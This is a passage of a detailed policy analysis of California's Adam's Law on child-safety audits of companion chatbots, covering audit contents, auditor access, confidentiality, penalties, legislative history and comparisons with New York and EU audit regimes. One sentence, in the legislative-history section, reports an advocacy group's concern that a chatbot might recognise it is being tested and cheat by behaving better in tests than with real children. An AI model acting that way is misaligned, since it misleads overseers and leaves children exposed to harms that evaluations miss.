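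The second part makes up for an omission in the section on risk assessments, which does not require an operator to test its mitigations after adopting them. Marlow tested its memory safeguards anyway and could show its auditor the results. An operator that added a sentence to its system prompt and never checked the effect would have no test results to show.

The third part overlaps with the first but also requires the auditor to describe the controls that make the policies work. Suppose a child tells the chatbot that she wants new football boots. The operator may show her a labelled advertisement for boots during that session, but it may not use the information to build a profile of her. To verify this, an auditor has to trace where the information goes after the session and who can use it, because chatting with the chatbot would not show either. The same section bans "dark patterns" in the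 safety features. These are designs that undermine a user's choices, and a parental control that takes nine screens to switch on might be one.

The fourth part covers material deviations from the law's requirements. A material deviation is a violation, even with the explanation that accompanies it. The auditor must report it to the client who is paying for the audit, which is awkward for both. An auditor under pressure could instead describe the same fault in the fifth part as a weakness in the controls, which sounds much less serious.

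The fifth part is the only one that expressly calls for an "assessment" and not just a description. Its wording on senior staff is garbled and could mean that employees must empower their own managers. It is presumably meant to establish whether someone senior is responsible for child safety and has enough authority to act. A good auditor would ask whether that person has ever delayed a release, and what happened next. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to name the executives responsible for harmful outputs and to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. Adam's Law does not require that separation, but an auditor could reasonably criticise a company whose head of child safety reports to its head of growth.

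The section does not specify what period the audit must cover. An auditor could check that the controls existed on one day in November 2028, or that they worked throughout the year. The word "adhered" favours checking the whole year, at least for a chatbot that children already use.

An operator must have an audit performed but does not have to pass it. If the auditor finds serious faults, the operator may still release its chatbot, although prosecutors can pursue it for those faults.

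### What AB 1405 adds to the report

AB 1405 has its own list of contents for every covered AI audit by a registered auditor. Besides the suggested fixes and the signed statement, the list in CalMatters includes:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documentation necessary to demonstrate their basis
- whether the company has implemented and followed its own safety standards, where these fall within the audit's scope
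- the limitations of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess

The third item can reveal faults that are not violations of Adam's Law. If Marlow's internal rules require a monthly test of its memory filter and staff skipped four months, the auditor must report the missed tests, even though no law requires monthly tests.

The fourth, probably the most useful, requires the auditor to disclose any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. The auditor would therefore likely report an operator's refusal to provide a test account. However, the operator's summary for the Attorney General only has to cover the five parts listed in Adam's Law, so the operator could leave these gaps out. The Attorney General might not learn, for example, that the auditor never saw the chatbot's conversation logs.

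Licensed accountants do not have to follow this list if their report covers the required subject matter and they comply with their profession's standards. Those standards have their own rules on missing evidence, so the exemption may make little difference in practice. The list also will not bind auditors who report before 2029, which is a larger gap.

### Auditing controls and testing the chatbot

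A controls audit examines how a company makes sure that its chatbot behaves safely, while a chatbot test examines how the chatbot behaves. For example, an audit would examine how the company prevents its chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, one of the 14 barred behaviours, and a test would check whether the chatbot does it.

Suppose Marlow has a written policy against romantic replies, a filter that blocks them on children's accounts, and a team that reviews the filter's alerts. The figures in the table are invented.

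| | Controls audit | Chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The policy, release records, interviews with staff and a sample of alerts | Conversations from test accounts registered to teenagers |
| Typical step | Confirm that the filter was on after each update and that someone reviewed the alerts | Pose as a 14-year-old who flirts for 20 exchanges and then suggests a romantic role-play |
| Typical result | Staff handled 38 of 40 sampled alerts correctly | The chatbot returned the flirtation in 12 of 400 conversations |
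| Main blind spot | Romantic replies that the filter missed | Whether anyone will test next month's version |

The controls audit can miss many failures. Suppose the model writes a romantic reply in 1 of every 200 conversations with children, and the filter blocks 90% of them. In 100,000 conversations, the model writes 500 romantic replies, the filter blocks 450 and children receive 50. An auditor who samples alerts can only find cases among the 450, and the staff may have handled all of those perfectly.

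But a chatbot test applies only to the version tested. Marlow might release dozens of updates before its next audit two years later, so a good score from November 2028 would be weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves in 2030. A company protects children for the whole period if it tests every update and has a manager who can stop a bad one. The legislature's focus on controls is therefore sensible, as long as auditors check that the controls catch real failures.

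Brinsa argues that the harm builds up over many exchanges, so governance based on documents misses it, and praises the law for focusing on whether the running product "does the right things". This description fits the barred behaviours fairly well but overstates what the audit section requires. Even for those behaviours, the operator only has to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them, so one romantic reply would not by itself prove a violation.

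### Whether the auditor must run new tests

The text does not clearly require an auditor to exchange any messages with the chatbot. It defines the audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes and systems. The report must document "the testing that was performed" on the operator's mitigations, which most naturally means tests the operator has already run. The auditor has a right to access documentation, but the text does not mention test accounts.

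There are also reasons to expect the audit to go beyond paperwork. An auditor cannot tell whether a company "adhered to" its policies just by reading them. The word "systems" could include the filters themselves, which are hard to assess without running content through them. Professional auditing standards also generally call for auditors to gather their own evidence.

Adam's Law is best read as requiring the auditor to test the controls, but not to run a large study of the chatbot's behaviour. Sampling alerts, or using a test account to confirm that the filter is on, would be enough. An earlier version of the bill would have settled the question, because it required the Attorney General to adopt "procedures for auditors to assess compliance", according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations.

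Auditors can do more than the minimum, and one cheap way is to repeat a sample of the operator's tests. If Marlow reported romantic replies in 3% of its test conversations, the auditor could rerun 100 of them and read the transcripts. About three should contain a romantic reply. If ten did, the auditor would have good reason to distrust Marlow's figure, because a result that high would occur less than once in 1,000 attempts if the figure were accurate.

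Independent test results would help an operator show a court that its measures were reasonable, so an operator that is confident in its product should welcome testing. However, the audit may be less rigorous if a less confident operator looks for an auditor who prefers to review documents instead.

### Access to documents

The auditor is entitled to all the documentation reasonably necessary for the audit. This should include risk assessments, earlier test results, release records and incident reports. It probably also includes stored conversations, because an auditor can hardly judge how a company handled a child's crisis without reading what the child wrote.

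The operator may impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, individual privacy or public safety. It can restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor from keeping or removing material, require the auditor to work on its premises and demand confidentiality. Some of these rules are plainly justified, because auditors should not take children's conversations about self-harm off the premises.

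The same security rules could also make an audit very difficult. An operator might require the auditor to read 10,000 pages in a locked room without taking notes. The section does not expressly require the rules to be reasonable, but the auditor could argue that such conditions deny the access auditors are legally entitled to. From 2029, the auditor would also have to describe any resulting material gap.

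A ban on keeping documents may conflict with AB 1405, which requires a registered auditor to retain documentation showing the basis for its results for at least ten years. An auditor can comply with both laws if it keeps its working papers and a precise index of the documents it read, while the operator keeps the originals. The audit contract should settle this in advance, because an auditor who accepted a total ban on notes could later be unable to prove how it reached its conclusions.

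The operator must keep the auditor's source documents and an unredacted copy of the report while the chatbot is deployed and for five years afterward. If Marlow withdrew its chatbot in June 2031, it would have to keep these records until June 2036. Its auditor would have to keep the file from the November 2030 audit until at least November 2040.

### Where the results go

The auditor delivers the report to the operator, and the operator writes both of the summaries that other people receive.

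| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Auditor | Operator | None of its own |
| Summary of the findings | Operator | Attorney General | 30 business days after the operator receives the report |
| High-level summary | Operator | Anyone who visits its website | 90 days after the operator receives the report |
| Copy of the full report | Auditor, with the operator's redactions | Attorney General, on request for cause | 30 business days after the request |

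The summary for the Attorney General must describe the findings on all five parts of the report, and one of the operator's officers must attest to its accuracy. The fourth part covers material deviations, so an accurate summary will show the Attorney General where the operator broke the law.

The public summary can be much vaguer. It must describe "the results of the auditor's assessment", but the section sets no minimum contents for it and requires no officer to vouch for it. Suppose Marlow's filter failed after an update and 600 children in California received romantic replies. Marlow could write on its website that the auditor found its controls "largely effective" and identified one problem, which Marlow has since fixed. A parent who read this would not know that the problem involved romantic replies or affected 600 children. If Marlow omitted the problem, a prosecutor could argue that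 it had failed to describe the results.

The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", which the law does not define. This could be circular, because the best evidence of cause may be in the report. An admitted deviation, a credible complaint or a death should be enough, but it is less clear whether an implausibly favorable summary would be.

The operator may make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and individual privacy. It must tell the Attorney General that it has withheld something and why. The section has no procedure for resolving disputes about redactions, so the Attorney General would probably have to take the operator to court.

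District attorneys and some city attorneys can also enforce Adam's Law, but they receive no summary and have no express right to request the report. A June version of the bill would have let the Attorney General share reports with other prosecutors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text omits this permission, so a district attorney investigating Marlow might need a court's help to obtain a report the Attorney General already has.

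### How far the confidentiality extends

The full report an operator submits to the Attorney General is confidential "notwithstanding any other law". The Attorney General may still use it for enforcement, and parts of it could become public if a case went to trial.

The rule that keeps the report secret doesn't mention the summary. A journalist could ask the Attorney General for Marlow's summary under California's public records law, and the request might succeed because the state constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly. The Attorney General could respond that releasing a detailed summary would defeat the purpose of keeping the report secret, or could rely on other exemptions, such as the one for investigation records.

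The rule should not stop a family from seeking the report in a lawsuit. The family would be asking the operator for its own copy, and sending a document to the Attorney General should not make every copy secret. A judge could order the family's lawyers not to publish the report.

### The case for secrecy

The legislature says the confidentiality rule is meant to protect the audited companies' proprietary information. TechNet had complained that audits would force companies to give sensitive technical and operational information to outsiders. It also objected to an earlier requirement to send the reports to the Attorney General, which it saw as compulsory disclosure to the government even if the reports stayed "nominally" confidential.

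This is a good reason to withhold some details, because a report that explained exactly how Marlow's filter recognises romantic replies would help competitors copy it and teenagers get around it. But the argument doesn't apply to most of what a parent would want to know. For example, a competitor gains very little from learning that Marlow left its filter off for 11 days.

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made a stronger argument about risk assessments, telling the Assembly committee that forced publication of confidential internal analyses could "chill candor and invite litigation". Audits raise the same problem, because auditors depend on employees to describe what went wrong, and employees might speak less freely if a newspaper could quote them.

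### The case for disclosure

The 42 attorneys general, by contrast, asked AI companies in their letter to let independent researchers evaluate AI systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. They also asked companies to commit publicly to releasing their safety test results.

Publishing the full audit reports would help parents choose between chatbots, but the effect on auditors may be more important. Almost nobody outside the company will read the full report, so a careless auditor is unlikely to be caught. If the reports were public, researchers could compare them and notice if one audit firm never finds a deviation.

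Other laws and bills provide for more public disclosure. South Carolina's attorney general posts the audit reports required by the state's children's design law online, according to BBB National Programs' *South Carolina AADC Compliance*. According to a separate analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a California bill on social media and the commercial sexual exploitation of minors proposed that platforms publish their audits within 90 days, with trade secrets redacted.

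A redacted public report would have been a better compromise than the one in Adam's Law. Section 21814 already lets operators remove trade secrets and private information from the copy they send to the Attorney General, so the legislature could have required them to publish that copy. Concerns about candour would remain, but auditors could reduce them by leaving out employees' names. The annual public report that was dropped would also have given outsiders more information than a company's own summary.

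### Complaints and investigations

By 1 January 2028, the Attorney General must set up a public channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots, separate from the incident channel that each operator must run.

The state's complaint channel will open a year before the first audits of existing chatbots are due. If 40 parents reported that Marlow's chatbot had told their children it loved them, the Attorney General would have good cause to request the audit report. But the law does not require the Attorney General to answer complaints, publish them or pass them to auditors. An auditor will probably see only complaints sent to the operator, unless the Attorney General shares the rest.

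The Attorney General also has powers that do not depend on Adam's Law. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 over incidents involving its models. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit in November alleging that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. A subpoena could also require a company to hand over its risk assessments.

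Using these powers well takes technical staff. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". They will need to read each summary closely enough to notice what an operator has left out.

The Attorney General may find a missing audit harder to notice than a bad one. The operators that need an audit by 1 January 2029 should all have sent summaries by about mid-February. The office would quickly notice if Google or Meta sent nothing, but it has no complete list of the companies that owe a summary, because operators do not have to register with the state or report their revenue.

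### The price of a missing audit

A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Skipping an audit would usually be intentional, since the deadline is in the statute. A company that reasonably miscalculated its revenue and thought it was exempt might have been only negligent, or not negligent at all.

These amounts are easy to apply when a chatbot sends romantic messages to 600 children, but much harder to apply to a missed audit, because no child experiences it directly.

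The number of children involved could be large. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that more than 2.1 million US Character.AI accounts are registered to minors. If California's share of those accounts matched its share of the US population, about 11.5%, it would have roughly 240,000. Suppose Marlow has 240,000 child users in California, misses its 2028 audit and never discovers the filter failure that affected 600 of them.

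| Children "affected" by the missing audit | Number | Maximum if negligent | Maximum if intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used the unaudited chatbot | 240,000 | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Those harmed by a fault that an audit would have found | 600 | $3 million | $9 million |
| Nobody, because an audit examines only the company | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The last reading is the least convincing. The penalties apply to "a violation of this chapter", which includes the audit section, so a court should be reluctant to conclude that they could never apply to that section. The middle reading is closest to the ordinary meaning of "affected", but the prosecutor would have to prove what a hypothetical audit would have found. The broadest reading is the easiest to apply, but it produces very large penalties for what may be a late report.

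A court could well choose the broadest reading and then award far less than the maximum. At $50 per child, Marlow would owe $12 million, which is several times the likely cost of the audit it skipped. Constitutional limits on excessive fines would also discourage a court from awarding billions.

Paperwork failures raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a summary reaches the Attorney General two weeks late, it is hard to identify a child who was affected by the delay. For such failures, a court order is more useful than a penalty, but the law expressly gives only the Attorney General the power to seek an order. Other prosecutors would have to rely on a clause that allows "any other relief the court deems proper".

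Prosecutors have a financial reason to bring cases. A penalty goes to the office that won it, or to a special law enforcement fund if the Attorney General brought the case. Prosecutors can also recover reasonable attorney's fees.

### What families can sue over

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over violations of the rules on the crisis protocol, the general safeguards, the default settings, the notices that the chatbot is an AI, and the barred behaviours. They can recover their actual losses and legal costs and ask for a court order. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, so embarrassment at a chatbot's declaration of love would probably not be enough.

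Risk assessments and audits are not on that list, so families cannot sue over them even if a child was seriously harmed. Families also cannot sue over the limits on data and advertising, or the rules on the design of safety features and the operator's incident channel. Another clause prevents them from using a violation as the basis for a private claim under the state's unfair competition law, a common route for consumer lawsuits in California.

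The legislature seems to have reserved private lawsuits for rules that directly shape what a child experiences. This is defensible, because an audit protects a child only if the auditor finds a fault and the company then fixes it. A family that sued over a missing audit would have to prove that both would have happened. If families didn't have to prove this, lawyers could sue on behalf of 240,000 children over a late report that had hurt none of them.

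If public prosecutors are busy or do not know that an audit is missing, the families with the most reason to care cannot act in their place.

A company's failure to get an audit could still help a family that sues over something else. If a 15-year-old suffered serious distress after Marlow's chatbot pretended to love her, her parents could sue over that prohibited behaviour. Marlow would have to show that its measures were reasonable, or at least answer evidence that they were not. Its defence would be weaker if it had skipped the audit that might have exposed the faulty filter.

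Families also keep their rights under other laws, including claims for negligence and defective products. SB 243 lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and this right still covers the SB 243 duties that survive, such as the suicide protocol. TechNet complained that one conversation could lead to a public prosecution and two kinds of private lawsuit. That remains possible after a suicidal child talks with a chatbot, but none of the private claims would make the operator liable for skipping an audit.

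## How the audit rules changed before enactment

Senate Bill 1119 began on 17 February 2026 as a single sentence stating the legislature's intent to pass a law about chatbots and children's safety. The assessment and audit rules first appeared in the text of 25 March. Lawmakers then amended the bill on 28 April, 25 June, 17 August and 28 August, and the last version became law. The marked-up texts in CalMatters (2026) show that the two August amendments changed the audit rules far more than the earlier ones did.

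| | 25 March to 25 June | 17 August | 28 August (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | By 1 July 2027, then before each new or substantially modified chatbot | Only before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audit | Every year | Every two years, and before every substantial modification | Every two years, and before riskier modifications; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
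| Rules for auditors | Attorney General must write them | In the bill; Attorney General may add regulations | In AB 1405; no regulations by the Attorney General |
| Full audit report | Goes to the Attorney General | Goes to the Attorney General; operator publishes a redacted copy | Goes to the Attorney General only on request, for cause |
| Attorney General's annual public report | From 2028 | None | None |
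| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes | Yes | No |
| General duty to avoid unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Punitive damages | For prosecutors and families | For families only | No express right |

### From a ban to a set of procedures

AB 1064, the 2025 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have barred children from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. That standard is very hard for a language model to meet because its replies vary, so almost any chatbot will eventually produce a forbidden one if enough children use it. An operator whose tests found one such reply in 10,000 conversations would have struggled to argue that another was unforeseeable.

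Newsom argued in his veto message that adolescents have to learn to use AI safely, and that the state could not prepare them by keeping the tools away. SB 1119 came out of meetings with interested groups in both houses, which the Senate Judiciary Committee describes as a response to the veto. Risk assessments and audits address his objection because a company can let children use its AI tools as long as it examines the risks and shows what it did about them.

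### The ballot measure and the parallel bill

The ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in early 2026 covered risk assessments and audits, along with age checks, content limits, privacy and enforcement. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 1119 sought to build on this framework. They did not compare the measure's audit terms with the bill's, so their analysis does not show which clauses of the March text came from the measure.

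Children Now, an advocacy group, and the business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) both preferred to argue over a bill rather than the ballot measure. Children Now complained that the measure had "numerous loopholes, partial protections" and serious limits on enforcement. The coalition disliked ballot measures because they reduced the role of the legislature and of the groups that lobby it.

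After the sponsors halted the measure, Common Sense Media registered its support for SB 1119. OpenAI publicly announced its support but is not listed as a registered supporter in the final Senate floor analysis. The committee analyses record no request from OpenAI about the audit clauses.

Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, through the Assembly. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff called it "virtually identical" to SB 1119 except for the remedies. The Assembly privacy committee passed AB 2023 by 13 votes to 2, with amendments to make it match SB 1119. By August Wicks and Bauer-Kahan had joined Senator Steve Padilla as joint authors of SB 1119, and Assembly staff expected it to go forward as the single bill for both efforts.

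### The texts of March, April and June

The March text would have required every operator to have a risk assessment and an independent audit each year. The Attorney General would have had until 1 January 2028 to adopt regulations on auditors' eligibility, independence and procedures, and on the contents of their reports. Audits would have begun 180 days after the regulations were adopted, possibly as late as the end of June 2028.

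The auditor would have sent the full report to the Attorney General within 90 days of finishing. The Attorney General would have kept it confidential but published an annual report on the industry, with a short summary of each audit, common failings, compliance rates and advice for parents. The first annual report could easily have been empty, because the duty to publish it began on 1 January 2028, before any audit had to take place.

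Researchers could have requested anonymised data combined from many audits. The Attorney General could also have shown them specific information from a report if they agreed to keep it confidential. The March text extended this second kind of access to child safety organisations, but the April amendments ended it. The Assembly privacy committee's April analysis lists that change among amendments, most of which it describes as responses to the industry coalition's concerns.

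The bill's March text required operators to mitigate only the risks that their own assessments identified. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected to that limit, and an April amendment extended the duty to any child safety risk.

The June amendments did not change the assessment and audit clauses. They mainly excluded chatbots that colleges offer only for education and those that employers offer only to their staff.

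### What each side asked for

CalChamber's coalition argued that yearly assessments of specific products were too prescriptive and would be unworkable. It wanted the legislature, not the Attorney General, to define the purpose of the audits. It also objected to punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, because prosecutors could have obtained them without proving that anyone was harmed.

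TechNet pointed out that the legislature had already dropped an audit requirement from SB 243 after companies objected. It argued that outside audits do not necessarily make products safer than a company's own thorough evaluations. The excerpt of its letter reprinted by the committee includes no evidence for this comparison.

The Civil Justice Association of California, another business group in the coalition, argued that audits need clear standards. It wrote that even career researchers still disagree about how technology affects minors, so an auditing firm could not settle the question. This objection is serious for audits that try to measure psychological harm, but much weaker for audits that check whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

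American Innovators Network objected to the cost of annual assessments and audits for startups. It also proposed a narrower law with safeguards against suicidal ideation, parental supervision tools and a ban on AI systems posing as licensed professionals.

The state's society of certified public accountants wanted its members exempt from the Attorney General's audit regulations, arguing that existing rules already governed this kind of work. It asked that other auditors meet similar standards of independence and competence. In July the Assembly committee's staff suggested aligning the audit rules with AB 1405 and SB 813, the two bills on AI auditors.

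The bill's supporters also disagreed about audits. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, considered risk assessments, third-party audits and incident reporting essential. Oakland Privacy wanted audits every two years instead of every year, and protections for users of all ages. Fathom, another group that sought amendments, preferred requirements that varied with each system's risk and suggested using the independent verification organizations proposed in SB 813.

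The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego School of Law, opposed AB 2023 in April because it thought the bill was too weak. It wanted the law to cover "substantial" harms, a lower threshold than "severe". It also wanted risk assessments to consider whether an AI system might recognise that it was being tested and cheat. If a chatbot behaved better in tests than with real children, the failure rates in its operator's assessment would be too low. No version of SB 1119 adopted either proposal. By July the institute was willing to support SB 1119 if its authors added parts of a New York bill that built on AB 1064.

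### The rewrite of 17 August

The August rewrite dropped annual risk assessments. It also replaced the list of factors an assessment had to consider with the summary of results and description of methods that the law now requires. The new clauses referred to the operator's "evaluation transparency report", a document the bill mentioned nowhere else, so someone had probably adapted the clauses from another text. The 28 August amendments corrected the phrase to "risk assessment".

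Audits moved from an annual to a two-year cycle, but operators would also have needed one before every substantial modification. An operator that made three such modifications in a year could have needed three audits instead of one. The first audit of an existing chatbot was due by 1 July 2027, with no exemption for small companies. Most of the audited duties had the same deadline, so auditors would have had little chance to see whether staff followed the new procedures.

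The rewrite put rules on auditors' independence into the bill itself and let the Attorney General decide whether to issue regulations. It removed the annual public report but would have required each operator to publish its auditor's report, with redactions only for users' personal information and trade secrets. This would have been more useful to outsiders, because researchers could have compared auditors' work directly instead of relying on summaries by the Attorney General or the companies.

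The most far-reaching addition was a general duty on operators to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor." It replaced the separate duty to mitigate risks. Because the audit at this stage assessed compliance with the whole chapter, an auditor would have had to consider whether the chatbot itself posed such a risk. If a breach of the general duty led to a covered harm, a family could also have sued and sought punitive damages. The same rewrite removed prosecutors' right to punitive damages.

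### The amendments of 28 August

Eleven days later, the final amendments removed the general duty. They restored the duty to mitigate, but only for risks "identified in the risk assessment", the same limit as in the March text. The broader duty that Consumer Attorneys of California had won in April was removed in August.

The amendments also changed what auditors must determine. The bill's 17 August text required them to determine whether the operator had "substantially complied" with the law, while the enacted text requires them to determine whether the operator has established and followed policies and practices to comply. The definition of the audit likewise changed from an audit "for compliance" to an assessment of internal controls.

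Most of the law's duties now cover only operators that admit children. The 17 August text, as worded, would also have required audits of adults-only chatbots. Forlini's report that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill fits this late change, although the legislative analyses record no such request.

Amendments delayed the first audit deadline by 18 months, to 1 January 2029, and gave smaller companies their temporary exemption. They required an extra audit only when the operator's own assessment shows that a modification increases risk. They also removed the deadline for assessing chatbots already on the market.

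The amendments removed most outside access to the audit results. Under the amended text, the Attorney General receives the operator's summary instead of the full report, and the operator's website carries a high-level summary instead of the redacted report. The amendments also removed researchers' access to audit data and the Attorney General's power to issue regulations under the chapter.

Besides deleting punitive damages, the legislature narrowed the right to sue. Every earlier version since March had allowed a harmed child to sue over a violation of any part of the chapter, including the assessment and audit rules, if the violation caused the harm. The enacted text limits those lawsuits to violations of particular protections. A court can still grant "any other relief" it considers proper, but a lawyer who argued that this included punitive damages would have to explain why the legislature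 deleted the explicit reference to them.

The 28 August text was also the first to carry the name Adam's Law. On 31 August the Assembly passed the bill and the Senate accepted the changes by 39 votes to 0. The official history records the Assembly vote as 69–4, but Padilla's press release gave it as 64–4.

### Which changes have a recorded reason

No policy committee examined either August version of the bill. The last policy committee hearing was on 1 July, and lawmakers made both rewrites later, on the Assembly floor. The final Senate floor analysis summarises all the Assembly's changes in one sentence, which mentions risk assessments, audits and narrower enforcement but gives no reasons. For several changes, the record includes a request for the same change but no statement that lawmakers made it because of that request.

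| Change | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Advocacy groups lose access to audit reports (April) | Part of a package that staff said mostly answered industry concerns |
| Link to AB 1405 (28 August) | Staff suggested aligning the two bills after the accountants' objection |
| End of annual assessments | Objections from CalChamber and American Innovators Network |
| Audits every two years | Oakland Privacy's request |
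| End of mandatory regulations by the Attorney General | CalChamber wanted the legislature to define the role of audits |
| End of automatic full reports to the state | TechNet's objection |
| End of punitive damages | CalChamber's objection to prosecutors' claims; TechNet also objected to families' claims |
| Revenue exemption | American Innovators Network's complaint about startups, but no explanation of the $500 million figure |
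| General duty added | Consumer Attorneys of California's request |
| General duty removed | No stated reason |
| End of the annual public report and researchers' access | No stated reason |
| First audits delayed to 2029 | No stated reason |

If an amendment matches a group's request, that is fairly weak evidence that the group caused the change, because several groups often wanted the same thing and legislators may have had their own reasons. American Innovators Network, for example, complained about the effect on startups, but the exemption also covers companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The network, CalChamber and TechNet were all still listed as opponents on 31 August, after the final amendments.

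The floor analyses also contain outdated descriptions of the bill. The analysis for the final Assembly vote reprints a supporter's letter saying that SB 1119 would require an annual risk assessment and audit standards developed by the Attorney General, but neither requirement was still in the bill.

### The estimate of state costs

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 13 August, before either rewrite. It expected lawsuits by prosecutors and families to create an unknown "but potentially significant" cost for the courts. Running a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour, so a ten-day trial at five hours a day would cost roughly $50,000. The committee warned that the extra work could increase demands on the state's general budget, which was already providing about $117.3 million in 2025–26 to make up for the courts' lost revenue.

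The committee said the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, would have to write the audit regulations, receive and protect the full reports, and publish the annual report. Enforcement costs would depend on how many cases the Attorney General chose to bring and how many were left to local prosecutors and families.

The August amendments removed the regulations and the annual report. The department will now receive summaries instead of a full report from every audit, but it must still run the complaint channel. The narrower right to sue should also reduce the number of court cases, so the enacted law will probably cost the state less than the bill the committee assessed.

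## What earlier audit laws have produced

Nobody has yet conducted a child safety audit under Adam's Law, so the best guide to how they may turn out is the record of earlier audits of other kinds. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union is now in its third round of audits of very large online platforms. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered outside assessments of Facebook's privacy practices. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested whether auditors report more honestly when the factories they inspect no longer choose and pay them.

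| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring software | The employer or its software supplier | Anyone, because the employer must post them |
| European Union, very large platforms | The platform | Anyone, apart from confidential parts |
| FTC order, Facebook | Facebook | The FTC; others had to request copies |
| Gujarat, usual system | The factory | The state regulator |
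| Gujarat, experiment | The auditor is assigned at random and paid from a central fund | The state regulator |
| Adam's Law | The operator | The Attorney General gets a summary and the public a vaguer one |

### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

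The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and gender group. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

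The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered, and one that uses no covered software owes no audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer with nothing to report from one that is hiding something.

The city's enforcement agency had trouble telling them apart too. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of its work. His team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The agency struggled most when employers neither disclosed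 their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency committed to most of the 13 recommendations.

Adam's Law also leaves companies to decide whether they are covered, and it does not require them to register. This should matter less at first than it did in New York, because the early audits concern a few well-known companies. Anyone can see that Google offers a chatbot, whereas a job applicant usually can't tell which software rejected her. The situation will be more like New York's in 2032, when small operators lose their exemption. It is already similar for decisions that companies make in private, such as whether an update counts as a substantial modification.

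New York's law has two advantages over California's. It requires a standard figure, which lets researchers compare employers, and it makes employers publish that figure. But Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability, the choice of metrics and the range of groups covered among the difficulties with the New York audits. Their firm sells software for such audits, so it has an interest in the subject. A single required figure for chatbots would raise harder questions, because researchers do not agree on how to measure emotional dependence.

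### Very large platforms in the European Union

The closest precedent is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), because it covers risk assessments, child safety and some of the same companies. An online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. The auditor judges each legal obligation separately and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company publishes the audit report and a second report on what it did about the recommendations.

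Adam's Law does not require auditors to give a separate verdict on each duty, or operators to publish a response. An operator could receive the same criticism in 2028 and 2030 without the public learning of it.

OpenAI will soon be subject to both the DSA and Adam's Law. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users. OpenAI's new duties apply from the end of December, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI will therefore probably complete a European audit before its first Californian one is due. The European audit is unlikely to replace the Californian one, because it will not cover most of the 14 barred behaviours or the limits on session length and memory.

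Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, conducted 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. The latest complete count covers the second round, from late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) examined the reports on 23 services:

| Result | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
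|---|---|---|
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

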